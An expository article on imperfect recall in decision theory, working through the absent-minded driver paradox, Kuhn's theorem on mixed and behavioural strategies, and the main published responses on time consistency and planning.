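# Absent-mindedness, imperfect recall and coherence arguments for rational agents

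## What does it mean for an agent to have perfect recall?

An agent has perfect recall if, at every choice it faces, it can reconstruct what it knew and what it did at each of its earlier choices. Otherwise, it has imperfect recall. People often have imperfect recall, as when they forget a name they once knew, or lock the door and a minute later cannot remember doing so. Absent-mindedness is a special case in which the agent cannot tell whether it has already faced its current choice. For example, someone at a medicine cabinet may not know whether this is his first visit of the morning.

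The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953, and for decades afterwards game theorists mostly studied agents that never forget. If an agent has perfect recall, the plan that is best at the outset stays best at every later step, so the agent does equally well whether it settles everything in advance or decides as it goes along. Standard methods for solving decision problems rely on this, as do many arguments that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, meaning that it must choose the option whose payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, have the highest average. To find out which of these methods and arguments still work for agents that forget, we need a precise account of what an agent knows and when.

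### Decision trees and information sets

Game theorists model a decision that unfolds over time as a decision tree, which is a branching sequence of choices and chance events. Each path through the tree ends in a payoff, a number that measures how good that outcome is for the agent.

Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land heads or tails. It can then stop and collect a payoff of 2, or play on. If it plays on, it has to name the side the coin landed on. The right answer earns a payoff of 4 and the wrong answer earns 0. The tree for this problem starts with a chance event that has two branches. Each branch leads to a choice between stopping and playing on, and playing on leads to a choice between "heads" and "tails".

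Information sets represent what the agent knows at each choice point. Each set is a group of choice points that the agent cannot tell apart, so it must follow the same rule at all of them. Every point in a set must offer the same actions, because the agent always knows which actions are available and could otherwise use them to tell the points apart (Farina, 2024, *Foundations of extensive-form games*).

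If the agent sees the coin and remembers it, each choice point forms a separate information set. The best plan is to play on and name the correct side, which guarantees a payoff of 4. If the agent instead forgets how the coin landed after deciding whether to play on, the two points at which it has to name a side belong to one information set, so it must give the same answer at both. If it always plays on and says "heads", its expected payoff is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. It can do better by stopping after heads, playing on after tails, and always answering "tails", because it then only has to answer when "tails" is correct. That plan has an expected payoff of ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3, and no plan beats it.

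### The formal condition

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) defines perfect recall in terms of the agent's "experience". The experience at a point is the sequence of information sets the agent has passed through and the actions it took at them, ending with its current information set. A decision problem has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same experience.

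The forgetful version of the coin problem fails this test. When the agent has to name a side, its experience is "saw heads, played on, must answer" if the coin landed heads and "saw tails, played on, must answer" if it landed tails. These experiences differ, yet the two points lie in one information set. If the agent could reconstruct its experience, it could tell the two points apart.

Kuhn's own definition used plans instead. If a plan can bring the agent to one point in an information set, the same plan must be able to bring the agent to every other point in that set, given suitable luck or moves by other players. The plan worth 3 in the coin problem breaks this rule, since it can lead to the final question after tails but never after heads. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, prove that Kuhn's condition is equivalent to the later one based on experience,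 even for infinitely long games. Kuhn's version makes it easier to see that an agent can learn about its position within an information set by reflecting on its own plan only if it lacks perfect recall.

Perfect recall is easy to confuse with perfect information. An agent has perfect information when every information set contains a single point, so that the agent always knows exactly where in the tree it is. A poker player lacks perfect information because she cannot see her opponent's cards, but she has perfect recall if she remembers her own cards and all the bets. Three versions of the coin problem show how the two properties differ.

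| Version of the coin problem | Perfect information | Perfect recall | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the coin and remembers it | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| The agent sees the coin, then forgets it | No | No | 3 |
| The agent never sees the coin | No | Yes | 2 |

The agent that never sees the coin has perfect recall because it has nothing to forget. It still does worse than the agent that sees the coin and later forgets, which can use the information before forgetting it.

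### Three ways to forget

In the coin problem, the agent forgets a fact about the world. An agent can also forget its own action, as in an example from Ariel Rubinstein's chapter *Modeling Limited Memory*. A user chooses a password, L or R, and later has to repeat it. The payoff is 1 for repeating L, 2 for repeating R, and 0 for a mismatch. When he has to repeat the password, the user knows that he chose one but not which one.

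Absent-mindedness is a stranger form of imperfect recall, in which a single course of events passes through the same information set more than once, so the agent cannot distinguish a decision point from a later one on the same path. The standard example is Piccione and Rubinstein's driver, who needs to take the second exit on a highway but cannot tell, at either exit, whether he has already passed one.

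These cases roughly match a 1999 result by Klaus Ritzberger, which Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger cite. It shows that perfect recall is equivalent to the combination of three independent conditions: players never forget what they knew, they never forget what they did, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for each player. Absent-mindedness violates the third condition most directly, but there are other ways to violate it. For example, a coin toss may determine whether an agent reaches information set X before Y or Y before X, and the agent may be unable to tell at either one whether it has already been to the other.

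*Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) shows that the line between forgetting facts and forgetting actions is not firm. It studies "A-loss recall", in which the agent can trace every loss of information back to forgetting one of its own actions, and proves that any problem without absent-mindedness has an equivalent with A-loss recall. The equivalent tree can be exponentially larger than the original. This is to be expected, because fast algorithms exist for single-agent problems with A-loss recall, while the general problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the trees grow).

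Some theorists doubt that absent-mindedness belongs in the model. Kuhn's original definition of a game excluded it. It cannot arise in Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's framework, where each choice is the set of outcomes it leaves open, and two choices available at the same information set may not share an outcome. The absent-minded driver reaches the second exit road by continuing once and then exiting, so that outcome belongs to both "continue" and "exit". This suggests that absent-minded problems are unusual mathematical objects, but it is a weaker reason to ignore them, since people do lose track of how many exits they have passed.

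An agent with a good memory can still have imperfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver might picture every intersection perfectly and still be unable to infer that he is at the seventeenth. They also assume that the agent has no outside aid, such as a notebook, to preserve the information it will lose. If it had one, the notebook would be part of the decision problem and the information sets would be different.

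### Strategies and Kuhn's theorem

A pure strategy assigns one action to each information set, including those the agent will not reach if it follows the strategy. The forgetful coin problem has three information sets with two actions each, so it has eight pure strategies.

An agent can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, it draws one pure strategy at random before the problem starts and then follows it. With a behavioural strategy, it has a probability for each action at each information set and makes a new draw every time it reaches that set.

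By Kuhn's theorem, if an agent has perfect recall, then for every mixed strategy there is a behavioural strategy that gives each end point of the tree the same probability, and vice versa. The behavioural strategy at an information set depends only on the pure strategies in the mixture that allow the agent to reach that set. The probability of each action there is the share of those strategies' total weight that belongs to the ones choosing it. This works because, with perfect recall, every point in the set requires the same earlier actions by the agent, so the same pure strategies allow the agent to reach each point. Thompson (1952), in the RAND Corporation research memorandum *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, credits Kuhn with the proof that perfect recall is sufficient for this conversion and proves that it is also necessary.

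The password problem shows what goes wrong. Consider the mixed strategy that tosses a coin once and then plays either L both times or R both times. It gives probability ½ to "L, L", ½ to "R, R", and zero to both mismatches. Now try to copy it with a behavioural strategy that chooses L with probability *p* at the first step and *q* at the second:

- The probability of "L, R" is *p*(1 − *q*). For this to be zero, either *p* = 0 or *q* = 1.
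- If *p* = 0, the user never starts with L, so "L, L" has probability zero.
- If *q* = 1, the user never ends with R, so "R, R" has probability zero.

No choice of *p* and *q* works. The mixed strategy succeeds because the user remembers the result of the initial coin toss, even though he forgets the password he entered. *Modeling Limited Memory* identifies this as a hidden assumption. The model restricts what an agent remembers about events in the tree, but it cannot represent an agent that forgets which strategy it adopted.

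The opposite conversion, from behavioural to mixed, requires only that the agent is not absent-minded. An agent that visits an information set twice can, under a behavioural strategy, draw separately on each visit and take different actions. No mixture of pure strategies can reproduce this, because each pure strategy fixes a single action for the information set.

### When randomising helps

For an agent that maximises expected utility, a mixed strategy is never better than the best of the pure strategies it mixes, because its expected payoff is an average of theirs. This holds with or without perfect recall. However, John Isbell showed in 1957 that a behavioural strategy can be strictly better than every pure strategy, but only if the agent is absent-minded. Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof.

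Suppose first that there is no absent-mindedness. Pick an information set and hold the agent's behaviour everywhere else fixed. Any path through the tree visits this set at most once, so the probability of each path contains at most one factor from it. The expected payoff therefore has the form

Σ *b*(*a*) *g*(*a*) + *g*,

where *b*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* at this information set, and neither *g*(*a*) nor *g* depends on those probabilities. The sum is a weighted average of the numbers *g*(*a*), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The agent loses nothing by choosing the action with the largest *g*(*a*) for certain. Repeating this step at every information set turns any behavioural strategy into a pure strategy that is at least as good.

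With absent-mindedness, some path passes through the same information set twice, with a different action on each visit. Suppose the end of that path has a payoff of 1 and every other end point has a payoff of 0. A pure strategy always takes the same action at that information set, so it never reaches the end of the path and earns 0. A behavioural strategy that gives every action some chance reaches it with positive probability, so its expected payoff is more than 0. This proves that every tree with absent-mindedness has some payoffs for which randomising is strictly better, though a pure strategy may still be best with other payoffs.

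The gain can be substantial. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent can pass through the same information set as many as three times. It receives 10 if it continues twice and then exits, 1 if it continues all three times, and 0 otherwise. If it continues with probability *x* on each visit, its expected payoff is *x*³ + 10*x*²(1 − *x*). Always continuing yields 1 and always exiting yields 0. The best value of *x* is 20/27 (about 0.74), which yields about 1.83 in expectation. Because the same probability applies on every visit, the expected payoff contains powers of *x*, so the averaging argument above does not apply.

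### One forgetful agent or many

The same trees can describe several people with a common goal. If two members of a team cannot communicate, the second does not know what the first has seen or done. The team, treated as one agent, then has imperfect recall, although no individual in it has forgotten anything. One reason Thompson gave for studying behavioural strategies is that a team may be unable to agree on a joint plan between rounds of play or to communicate during a round.

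Gimbert and colleagues use a game in which Alice and Bob each choose a side of a coin after the roll of a fair three-sided die marked 0, 1 and 2. They win if their choices match on an even number or differ on an odd one. In the simplest version, neither sees the die, and Bob does not see Alice's choice. If we treat the team as a single agent, it forgets its first action before taking its second. Since there is no absent-mindedness, Isbell's result applies, and some pure strategy is optimal. If both always choose heads, they win whenever the die shows 0 or 2, which has probability ⅔, and no strategy does better.

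Isbell had in mind an organisation that issues instructions to members who share the same interests and act on different occasions. The organisation may have to keep those instructions simple, or its members may be unable to tell one another what has happened. If it gives the same instruction to everyone who might act, and none of them knows whether a colleague has already acted, the organisation is in the position of an absent-minded agent. The mathematics is identical for a team and a single person, but it is less obvious that the same advice suits both. A single person can at least hope to control what he does next time, while a team member controls only her own action. Similar questions come up for teams of AI agents.

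### What depends on memory

Backward induction solves a decision tree from its last choices to its first, taking the later solutions as given. With perfect information, it always finds an optimal plan. When the agent forgets, it is less clear how to start. In the forgetful coin problem, the best answer to the final question depends on whether the agent plays on after heads, after tails or after both, so the agent cannot solve the last choice before considering the earlier ones.

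Under the one-shot deviation principle, a plan is optimal if no change of action at a single information set improves it, provided the agent has perfect recall and suitable beliefs at every information set. This lets an agent check a long plan one information set at a time. The password problem suggests why the principle requires perfect recall. A user who plans to enter L twice receives 1, and changing either entry alone reduces this to 0. He gets 2 only if he changes both entries to R.

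A coherence argument tries to show that an agent whose preferences or beliefs break a given rule will, in some situation, choose an option that is worse by its own standards. Many of these arguments use a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to give up something it could have kept, for no gain. An agent that remembers earlier offers might notice the pattern and refuse the next one, whereas a forgetful agent might accept the same offer twice. Piccione and Rubinstein construct a case in which an agent with one plausible set of beliefs about its position accepts a bet that looks favourable each time, yet expects to lose money overall because it sometimes accepts twice.

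## Why does the absent-minded driver seem to want to change his plan?

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, an absent-minded driver sits in a bar planning his trip home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and has to spend the night at a motel at the end of the highway (payoff 1). At an exit, he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one, so the two exits lie in one information set and he has to follow the same rule at both. He is aware of his absent-mindedness when he makes his plan.

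### The driver without a coin

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. If he plans to exit, he will leave the highway at the first exit and get 0. If he plans to continue, he will end up at the motel and get 1. Neither plan gets him home, so his best plan is to continue.

He sets off and comes to an exit. Since he plans to continue, he will pass both exits, and it seems reasonable for him to assign probability ½ to being at each one. Exiting now would then be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while continuing would be worth only 1. He now thinks he should exit, although he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit and he still wants the same things.

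If the argument for exiting is good, he would also have accepted it at the first exit and never reached the second. So he must be at the first exit, where he should continue. But if he is the kind of driver who continues, he is as likely to be at the second exit as at the first, and exiting looks better again.

The reasoning is circular because the probability that the driver is at the second intersection depends on the rule he follows. In the statistician Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice, the possible states of the world do not depend on what the agent does. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that "being at the second intersection" is not a state of this kind, since the driver gets there only by continuing at the first.

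### The driver with a coin

The driver can do better if he randomises. Suppose he has a biased coin that tells him to continue with probability *p*, and he tosses it afresh at every exit. This is a behavioural strategy. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − *p*, gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*². In the bar, he values this plan at

0 × (1 − *p*) + 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

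Flipping a fair coin gives him an expected payoff of 5/4, which is better than the 1 he gets by always continuing. The slope of the expression is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. Continuing with that probability is the ex ante optimal plan, and its expected payoff is 4/3.

Now suppose he reaches an exit and reviews the plan. Let *a* be the probability he assigns to being at the first exit. He considers adopting a rule *p* for the rest of the trip, meaning for this exit and for any later one. If he is at the first exit, the whole trip is still ahead of him, and the rule is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². If he is at the second, he gets 1 by continuing and 4 by exiting, so the rule is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*. Its expected payoff is therefore

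*a*(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − *a*)(4 − 3*p*).

The slope of this expression in *p* is *a*(4 − 6*p*) − 3(1 − *a*), or 7*a* − 3 − 6*ap*. It is zero when

*p* = (7*a* − 3)/(6*a*).

If *a* is below 3/7, this formula gives a negative number and the driver should exit. The formula gives 2/3, the value he chose in the bar, only if *a* = 1, so he will be content with his plan only if he is certain that he has not yet passed an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein find this certainty unreasonable, since he reaches the second exit on two trips out of three.

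A more natural belief comes from counting visits over many trips. The driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on a fraction *p* of them, so *a* = 1/(1 + *p*). These are thirding beliefs. In the bar he planned to continue with probability 2/3, which makes *a* 3/5 and the revised optimum (4.2 − 3)/3.6 = 1/3. He now wants to continue with probability 1/3. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calculates in *The Absentminded Driver* (2008) that the driver values the new rule at 9/5 and the old one at 8/5.

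However, a driver who makes this change at every exit averages only 4 × 1/3 − 3 × 1/9 = 1 per trip, compared with 4/3 under the original plan. The estimate of 9/5 assumes that he follows the new rule from now on but followed the old one until now. If he is at the second exit, it assumes that he had a 2/3 chance of getting past the first, but a driver who revises his plan at every exit has only a 1/3 chance.

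Changing the driver's beliefs does little to resolve the conflict. Halving beliefs put *a* at 2/3 under the original plan, and the formula then gives 5/12 as the best probability of continuing. Schwarz argues that halving beliefs remove the conflict, but only if the driver also changes how he estimates what his coin will do at the first exit.

### The plan he would not revise

If the driver revises his plan, he should also revise his beliefs, since he would have made the same revision at an earlier exit. His new beliefs may give him a reason to revise the plan again. To find out where this process ends, we can put *a* = 1/(1 + *p*) into the formula for the revised optimum. If he currently continues with probability *p*, he will want to continue with probability (4 − 3*p*)/6. The table shows the result for several starting points.

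| Current probability of continuing | Value in the bar | Belief that this is the first exit | Value at an exit | Probability he would switch to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 3/5 | 8/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 32/27 | 9/13 | 64/39 | 4/9 |

Starting from the best plan, he moves from 2/3 to 1/3, then to 1/2, then to 5/12, in ever smaller steps. He would keep his plan only when *p* = (4 − 3*p*)/6, which gives *p* = 4/9. The only time-consistent rule is therefore to continue with probability 4/9. In the bar, this rule is worth 16/9 − 16/27 = 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 from the best plan and even less than the 5/4 from a fair coin. Under perfect recall, optimality and time consistency always go together, but the absent-minded driver has no plan with both properties.

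These calculations hold the driver's belief fixed while he compares rules, and adjust it to match his choice only afterwards. Schwarz also considers a driver who lets the belief vary with the rule he is considering, on the grounds that he would have made the same choice before. At an exit, such a driver values a rule at (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*). This value is highest, at about 1.67, when *p* is about 0.53, so he still departs from the plan he made in the bar, though by less.

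Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), describes a test that shows the same conflict. Suppose that at each exit the driver runs a computer program that works out the rational rule for any problem of this form. He can then type Y to carry out its recommendation, or N to replace it from now on with a program that continues with some stated probability *p*\*. If the first program computes the rational rule, it seems that he should type Y whatever *p*\* is.

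But suppose it recommends 2/3, and the driver believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit. Typing Y is worth 8/5 to him, while typing N is worth 8/5 + (6/5)*p*\* − (9/5)*p*\*². He therefore prefers N whenever *p*\* lies between 0 and 2/3. The only recommendation that he would never want to replace is the time-consistent one. (One sentence of the reply gives this as continuing with probability 5/9, where it should say exiting.)

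Piccione and Rubinstein defend the version without a coin against some critics, who saw little of interest in it because a driver who can randomise does better. They argue that rationality concerns choice from a given set of alternatives, that a driver may not have a randomising device, and that the example is most paradoxical without one.

They also construct a problem in which the agent is free to randomise but has no reason to. It chooses left or right up to twice at one information set, then once at a second. It gets 1 for going left all three times, 3 for left, right, right, and 0 for anything else. If it goes left with probability *x* at the first set and *y* at the second, its expected payoff is *x*²*y* + 3*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). This is highest when the agent always goes left, which guarantees a payoff of 1. But when the agent reaches the first set under this plan, it is equally likely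 to be on either visit. Going right from then on would earn 3 if this is the second visit and 0 if it is the first, for an expected payoff of 1.5. So the agent wants to abandon its plan even though the plan involves no randomising.

### Worth 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 on the road

The table also shows that, puzzlingly, the driver values the trip more at an exit than in the bar, even if he keeps to the best plan and never thinks of revising it. He values it at 4/3 in the bar and at 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 8/5 at an exit. *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness* (Grove and Halpern, 1997) drew attention to this shift. In the bar, the driver would regard 4/3 as a fair price for giving up the trip, but he would refuse it at an exit, although he was certain all along that he would reach one.

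We can see where the extra value comes from by counting nine typical trips. On three of them he takes the first exit and gets 0, on two he gets home, and on four he ends up at the motel. The total payoff is 2 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 12, or 4/3 per trip. Over the same nine trips he comes to an exit fifteen times, nine times at the first and six at the second. If we average over these visits instead of over trips, we count each positive payoff twice, because those trips reach both exits. The average is then 24/15 = 8/5, which is higher because the trips that pay 0 are counted only once.

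This shift in value can occur without any choice. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replace the driver with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections that the passenger cannot tell apart. At the start, he gives the car a 1/4 chance of reaching the end of the highway. At an intersection, he assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first and 1/3 to being at the second, so his estimate rises to 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

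Suppose someone offers the driver a $30 lottery ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end. At the start he expects to lose $5 on it and refuses. He is right to refuse, even though he knows he will want the ticket later. At an intersection he expects to gain about $3.33 and accepts, because he may be at the second intersection, where the ticket is a good buy. At the first it is still a bad buy, just as it is at the start.

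Buying at every intersection is also sensible when the passenger assesses it from the start, because he gains $5 per trip on average. With probability ½ he buys one ticket and loses $30, with probability ¼ he buys two and loses $60, and with probability ¼ he buys two and both pay out, for a net gain of $140. His valuation changes on the road, but he has no reason to change his plan. The driver's change of valuation is therefore separate from his wish to exit more often. Aumann and colleagues also show that the value can shift without absent-mindedness. In their second example, the passenger's probability of reaching a destination starts at 1/3 and is certain to become ½.

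Grove and Halpern argue that, under absent-mindedness, the expected value partway through a decision problem is not well defined without further assumptions. They add that the assumptions that support a figure like 8/5 for the driver's valuation at an exit also make that figure unsurprising. Even so, Schwarz notes that the driver could lose money if his valuation of a coin changes between the bar and the first exit, because a trader could buy the coin from him at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one.

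### How this differs from a change of taste

Economists have a standard account of why people often abandon their plans. The classic treatment is Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which considers agents who give less weight to rewards the further off they are. An agent that discounts exponentially, so that each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction, never changes its mind about which of two future rewards it prefers. Agents that discount in any other way can change their minds.

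For example, suppose someone gives full weight to rewards today and half weight to all later ones. She can have a reward of 10 in ten days or 15 in eleven. She now values these at 5 and 7.5, so she plans to wait for the 15. On the tenth day, the 10 is worth 10 to her and the 15 is still worth 7.5, so she takes the 10. If she foresees this, she may want to commit herself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before sailing past the Sirens.

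The driver, by contrast, prefers home to the motel and the motel to the disastrous area throughout the trip, and he gives these outcomes the same payoffs at an exit as in the bar.

A plan can also look worse once the agent learns something. In the forgetful coin problem, the best plan tells the agent to stop if it sees heads, but on seeing heads it would rather play on and answer "heads", which would earn it 4 instead of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein use a problem of this form to show that time inconsistency does not require absent-mindedness. But that agent has seen how the coin landed and will forget it by the final question. The driver has not observed any chance event that he was uncertain about in the bar. If anything, he knows less than before, because in the bar he knew that both exits were still ahead of him.

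Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, argue that the driver does learn something when he sees an exit. He can rule out that he took the first exit some time ago and is already on the road to the disastrous area. In the bar, he had to allow for a later moment when this would be true. On their view, he should update on this information, so it is no surprise that his best choice changes. But the information is unusual, because it concerns what time it is for him and he was certain in the bar that he would receive it.

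### Two principles in conflict

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the conflict to two principles. The first is that an agent that has chosen an optimal plan does not need to recheck it when it acts, unless its information or preferences have changed. The driver knew he would reach an exit and still wants the same things, so he should stick to his plan. The second is that an agent should always choose whatever maximises its expected payoff, given its current beliefs. The driver believes he may be at the second exit, so he should exit more often than he planned.

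An agent with perfect recall can always follow both principles, but the driver has to give up one of them or show that he has misapplied it. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the ex ante optimal plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they take no firm view on what is wrong with the reasoning at the exit. Aumann and colleagues, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road but deny that this leads to inconsistency.

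## How have theorists resolved the driver's conflict?

In 1997 *Games and Economic Behavior* published Piccione and Rubinstein's paper together with a set of responses. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein classify the responses by how they answer two questions. Does the driver plan before he sets off? And when he comes to an exit, does he control only what he does there, or also what he will do at a later exit?

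In Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis, the driver makes a plan and then, at an exit, can choose a new rule for the rest of the trip. In the bar he wants to continue with probability 2/3, but at an exit he wants to lower that to 1/3. Most respondents gave up one of the assumptions in this analysis, and nearly all of them concluded that the driver should follow the plan he made in the bar.

### Control over the present exit only

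In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry keep the planning stage but limit what the driver controls afterwards. At each exit, he can determine his action "only there, and not at the other intersection". So when he considers changing his action, he has to treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, even though he knows he reasons the same way there.

Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3. He then gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit and 2/5 to being at the second.

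- If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second. This is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- If he continues now from the second exit, he gets 1. If he continues from the first, he reaches the second exit and follows his plan there, which is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Both actions are worth the same, so he has no reason to deviate from his plan.

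Piccione and Rubinstein's driver expected to gain 1/5 by lowering his probability of continuing to 1/3. All of that gain depends on his choice at the first exit also determining what he does at the second, so a driver who controls only his present action cannot count on it. The original driver is at the first exit with probability 3/5, and under the new rule he continues past it with probability 1/3. At the second exit, the new rule raises his expected payoff from 2 to 3, so the gain is 3/5 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/5.

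No other rule passes the test. If the driver continues with probability *p*, exiting now is worth 4*p*/(1 + *p*) and continuing now is worth (4 − 2*p*)/(1 + *p*). The value of continuing minus the value of exiting is (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*), so he would rather continue if *p* is below 2/3 and exit if it is above. The numerator, 4 − 6*p*, is also the slope with respect to *p* of the plan's value as calculated in the bar, so both calculations give the same rule.

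Aumann, Hart and Perry call a strategy "action-optimal" if no change of action on a single visit improves it. Such a strategy is a CDT equilibrium. In their passenger paper, they add that any decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage. Board constructs a counterexample in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, but to do so he drops the usual assumption that each choice point belongs to exactly one information set.

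A plan can pass this test and still be poor, which is why the planning stage matters. In Tewolde and colleagues' example, the agent gets 10 only if it continues twice and then exits. If it plans always to exit, it gets nothing, and changing its action on a single visit doesn't help, because it would then exit on the next. To reach the best plan, which is worth about 1.83, it has to change its behaviour on several visits together. Aumann, Hart and Perry hold that an absent-minded agent can coordinate in this way only before it starts out.

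Their answer does not help a driver who has no coin. If he plans to continue, he still prefers to exit. If he plans to exit, he must be at the first exit, and continuing once would get him home. Neither plan passes the test, although continuing is clearly the better plan. Wei Dai makes this point in a LessWrong post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*. He asks why the driver should not remember or recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out. Updateless decision theory recommends this: an agent should act on the policy that looks best from the outset, whatever it now believes about its position. The rule works with or without a coin. However, as one commenter on the post complains, the rule never uses the probability of being at the first exit, so it does not explain what is wrong with a calculation that does.

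Several later authors also deny that the driver has a reason to change his plan. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that the driver comes to value his strategy differently on the road, even though he expected the change in his circumstances all along. Rabinowicz argues that this only seems to give the driver a reason to abandon the strategy. He describes his diagnosis as close to Aumann, Hart and Perry's, though he reaches it by a different analysis. Uzi Segal and Nicola Dimitri independently developed accounts on which the driver chooses consistently, and Dimitri later extended the result to a large class of finite decision problems without chance events.

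### Two agents in place of one driver

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) removes the planning stage. He argues that modellers can and should describe decision problems so that no information set contains two choice points on the same path. He attributes the paradox to a model that violates basic, often unstated, foundations of decision theory.

He replaces the driver with two agents who share the driver's payoffs. Each is equally likely to be the one at the first exit, and an agent who has to act does not know which exit he is at. If one agent continues with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, their expected payoff is

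2*p* + 2*q* − 3*pq*.

When *p* and *q* are equal, this becomes 4*p* − 3*p*², the expected payoff of the plan the driver makes in the bar. If one agent continues with probability 2/3, the other gets the same expected payoff whatever he does. So if both continue with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing his behaviour alone, which makes this an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium in which both agents continue with the same probability.

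Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, observes that Gilboa's argument is essentially the same as Aumann, Hart and Perry's. He also credits Gilboa's version with clearly resolving Grove and Halpern's puzzle about why the trip is worth 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 at an exit. In the two-agent game, an agent who has to act learns that his partner did not come first and take the first exit, since he would then never have had to act. That outcome had probability ½ × 1/3 = 1/6 and a payoff of 0, so ruling it out raises the expected payoff to 8/5. The two cases average out to 5/6 × 8/5 + 1/6 × 0 = 4/3, as they should when someone receives ordinary news.

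The original driver receives no such news, because he was certain to reach an exit. Gilboa's resolution therefore depends on whether the two-agent game represents the driver's puzzle fairly. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that it does. They find it hard to believe that anyone would think of the trip as involving two selves, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. They also object that Gilboa's model assumes from the start that the driver does not control his later actions.

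The two-agent game also has outcomes that the driver cannot achieve. Suppose one agent always continues and the other always exits. Half the time the agent who continues comes first, and they get home. The other half, the agent who exits comes first, and they end up in the disastrous area. Their expected payoff is 2, and neither can raise it by changing strategy alone. A single driver who has to follow the same rule at both exits can expect at most 4/3.

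Gilboa's restriction on information sets has a long history. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, notes that Reinhard Selten, like Kuhn, excluded absent-mindedness from the definition of a game. Peter Streufert, however, allows games with absent-mindedness in *The Category of Node-and-Choice Extensive-Form Games* (2020), where he treats freedom from absent-mindedness as a substantial property that only some games have.

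Rapsch's *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) extends Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's framework, in which absent-mindedness cannot arise. He represents uncertainty about the outside world as a forest of decision trees, one of which is real, and specifies what each agent learns about which one it is. He calls the resulting models "stochastic extensive forms". One of his examples, which also appears in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024), is Gilboa's version of the driver. With two agents who randomise privately, it is a well-formed game with perfect recall.

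This shows that Gilboa's game satisfies strict formal requirements, but not that a person who loses track of exits is two agents. The extra equilibrium worth 2 is a reason to think he is not.

### Changes that a later self would not notice

Battigalli starts from a problem in which the agent forgets what she has seen. His example can be restated with a coin. The agent can take a payoff of 3 at the outset or watch a fair coin land. If she watches, she can then stop for a payoff of 2 or play on. If she plays on, she forgets how the coin landed and then has to name the side. She gets 5 for correctly answering "heads", 6 for correctly answering "tails" and 0 for a wrong answer. The best plan is to watch, stop after heads, play on after tails and answer "tails", which has an expected payoff of ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4.

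Suppose the coin lands heads. Battigalli argues that she should still stop and take 2, even though playing on and answering "heads" would pay 5. By the time she has to answer, she will have forgotten how the coin landed, and nothing will suggest to her that she has departed from the plan. She will assume that she followed it, infer that the coin landed tails and answer "tails", which would earn her 0.

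Battigalli therefore proposes a weaker requirement, "constrained time consistency". When the agent reviews its plan, it controls its action on the present visit and its behaviour at information sets that the plan would never reach. It expects to follow the plan at every other information set. With perfect recall, this requirement is equivalent to ordinary time consistency, because the agent remembers any deviation and the original plan would never reach the information sets that follow it.

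On Battigalli's approach, the driver cannot change what he will do at the next exit, because that exit lies within his plan. The calculation is the same as Aumann, Hart and Perry's and again supports continuing with probability 2/3. Battigalli adopts their treatment of absent-mindedness and says he has nothing to add to that part of the debate.

He proves that every ex ante optimal plan is constrained time consistent, but some worse plans are too. In the coin example, one such plan is to play on after heads, stop after tails and always answer "heads", which has an expected payoff of only 3.5. The agent has no reason to deviate from it, because if she played on after tails, she would answer "heads" and get nothing.

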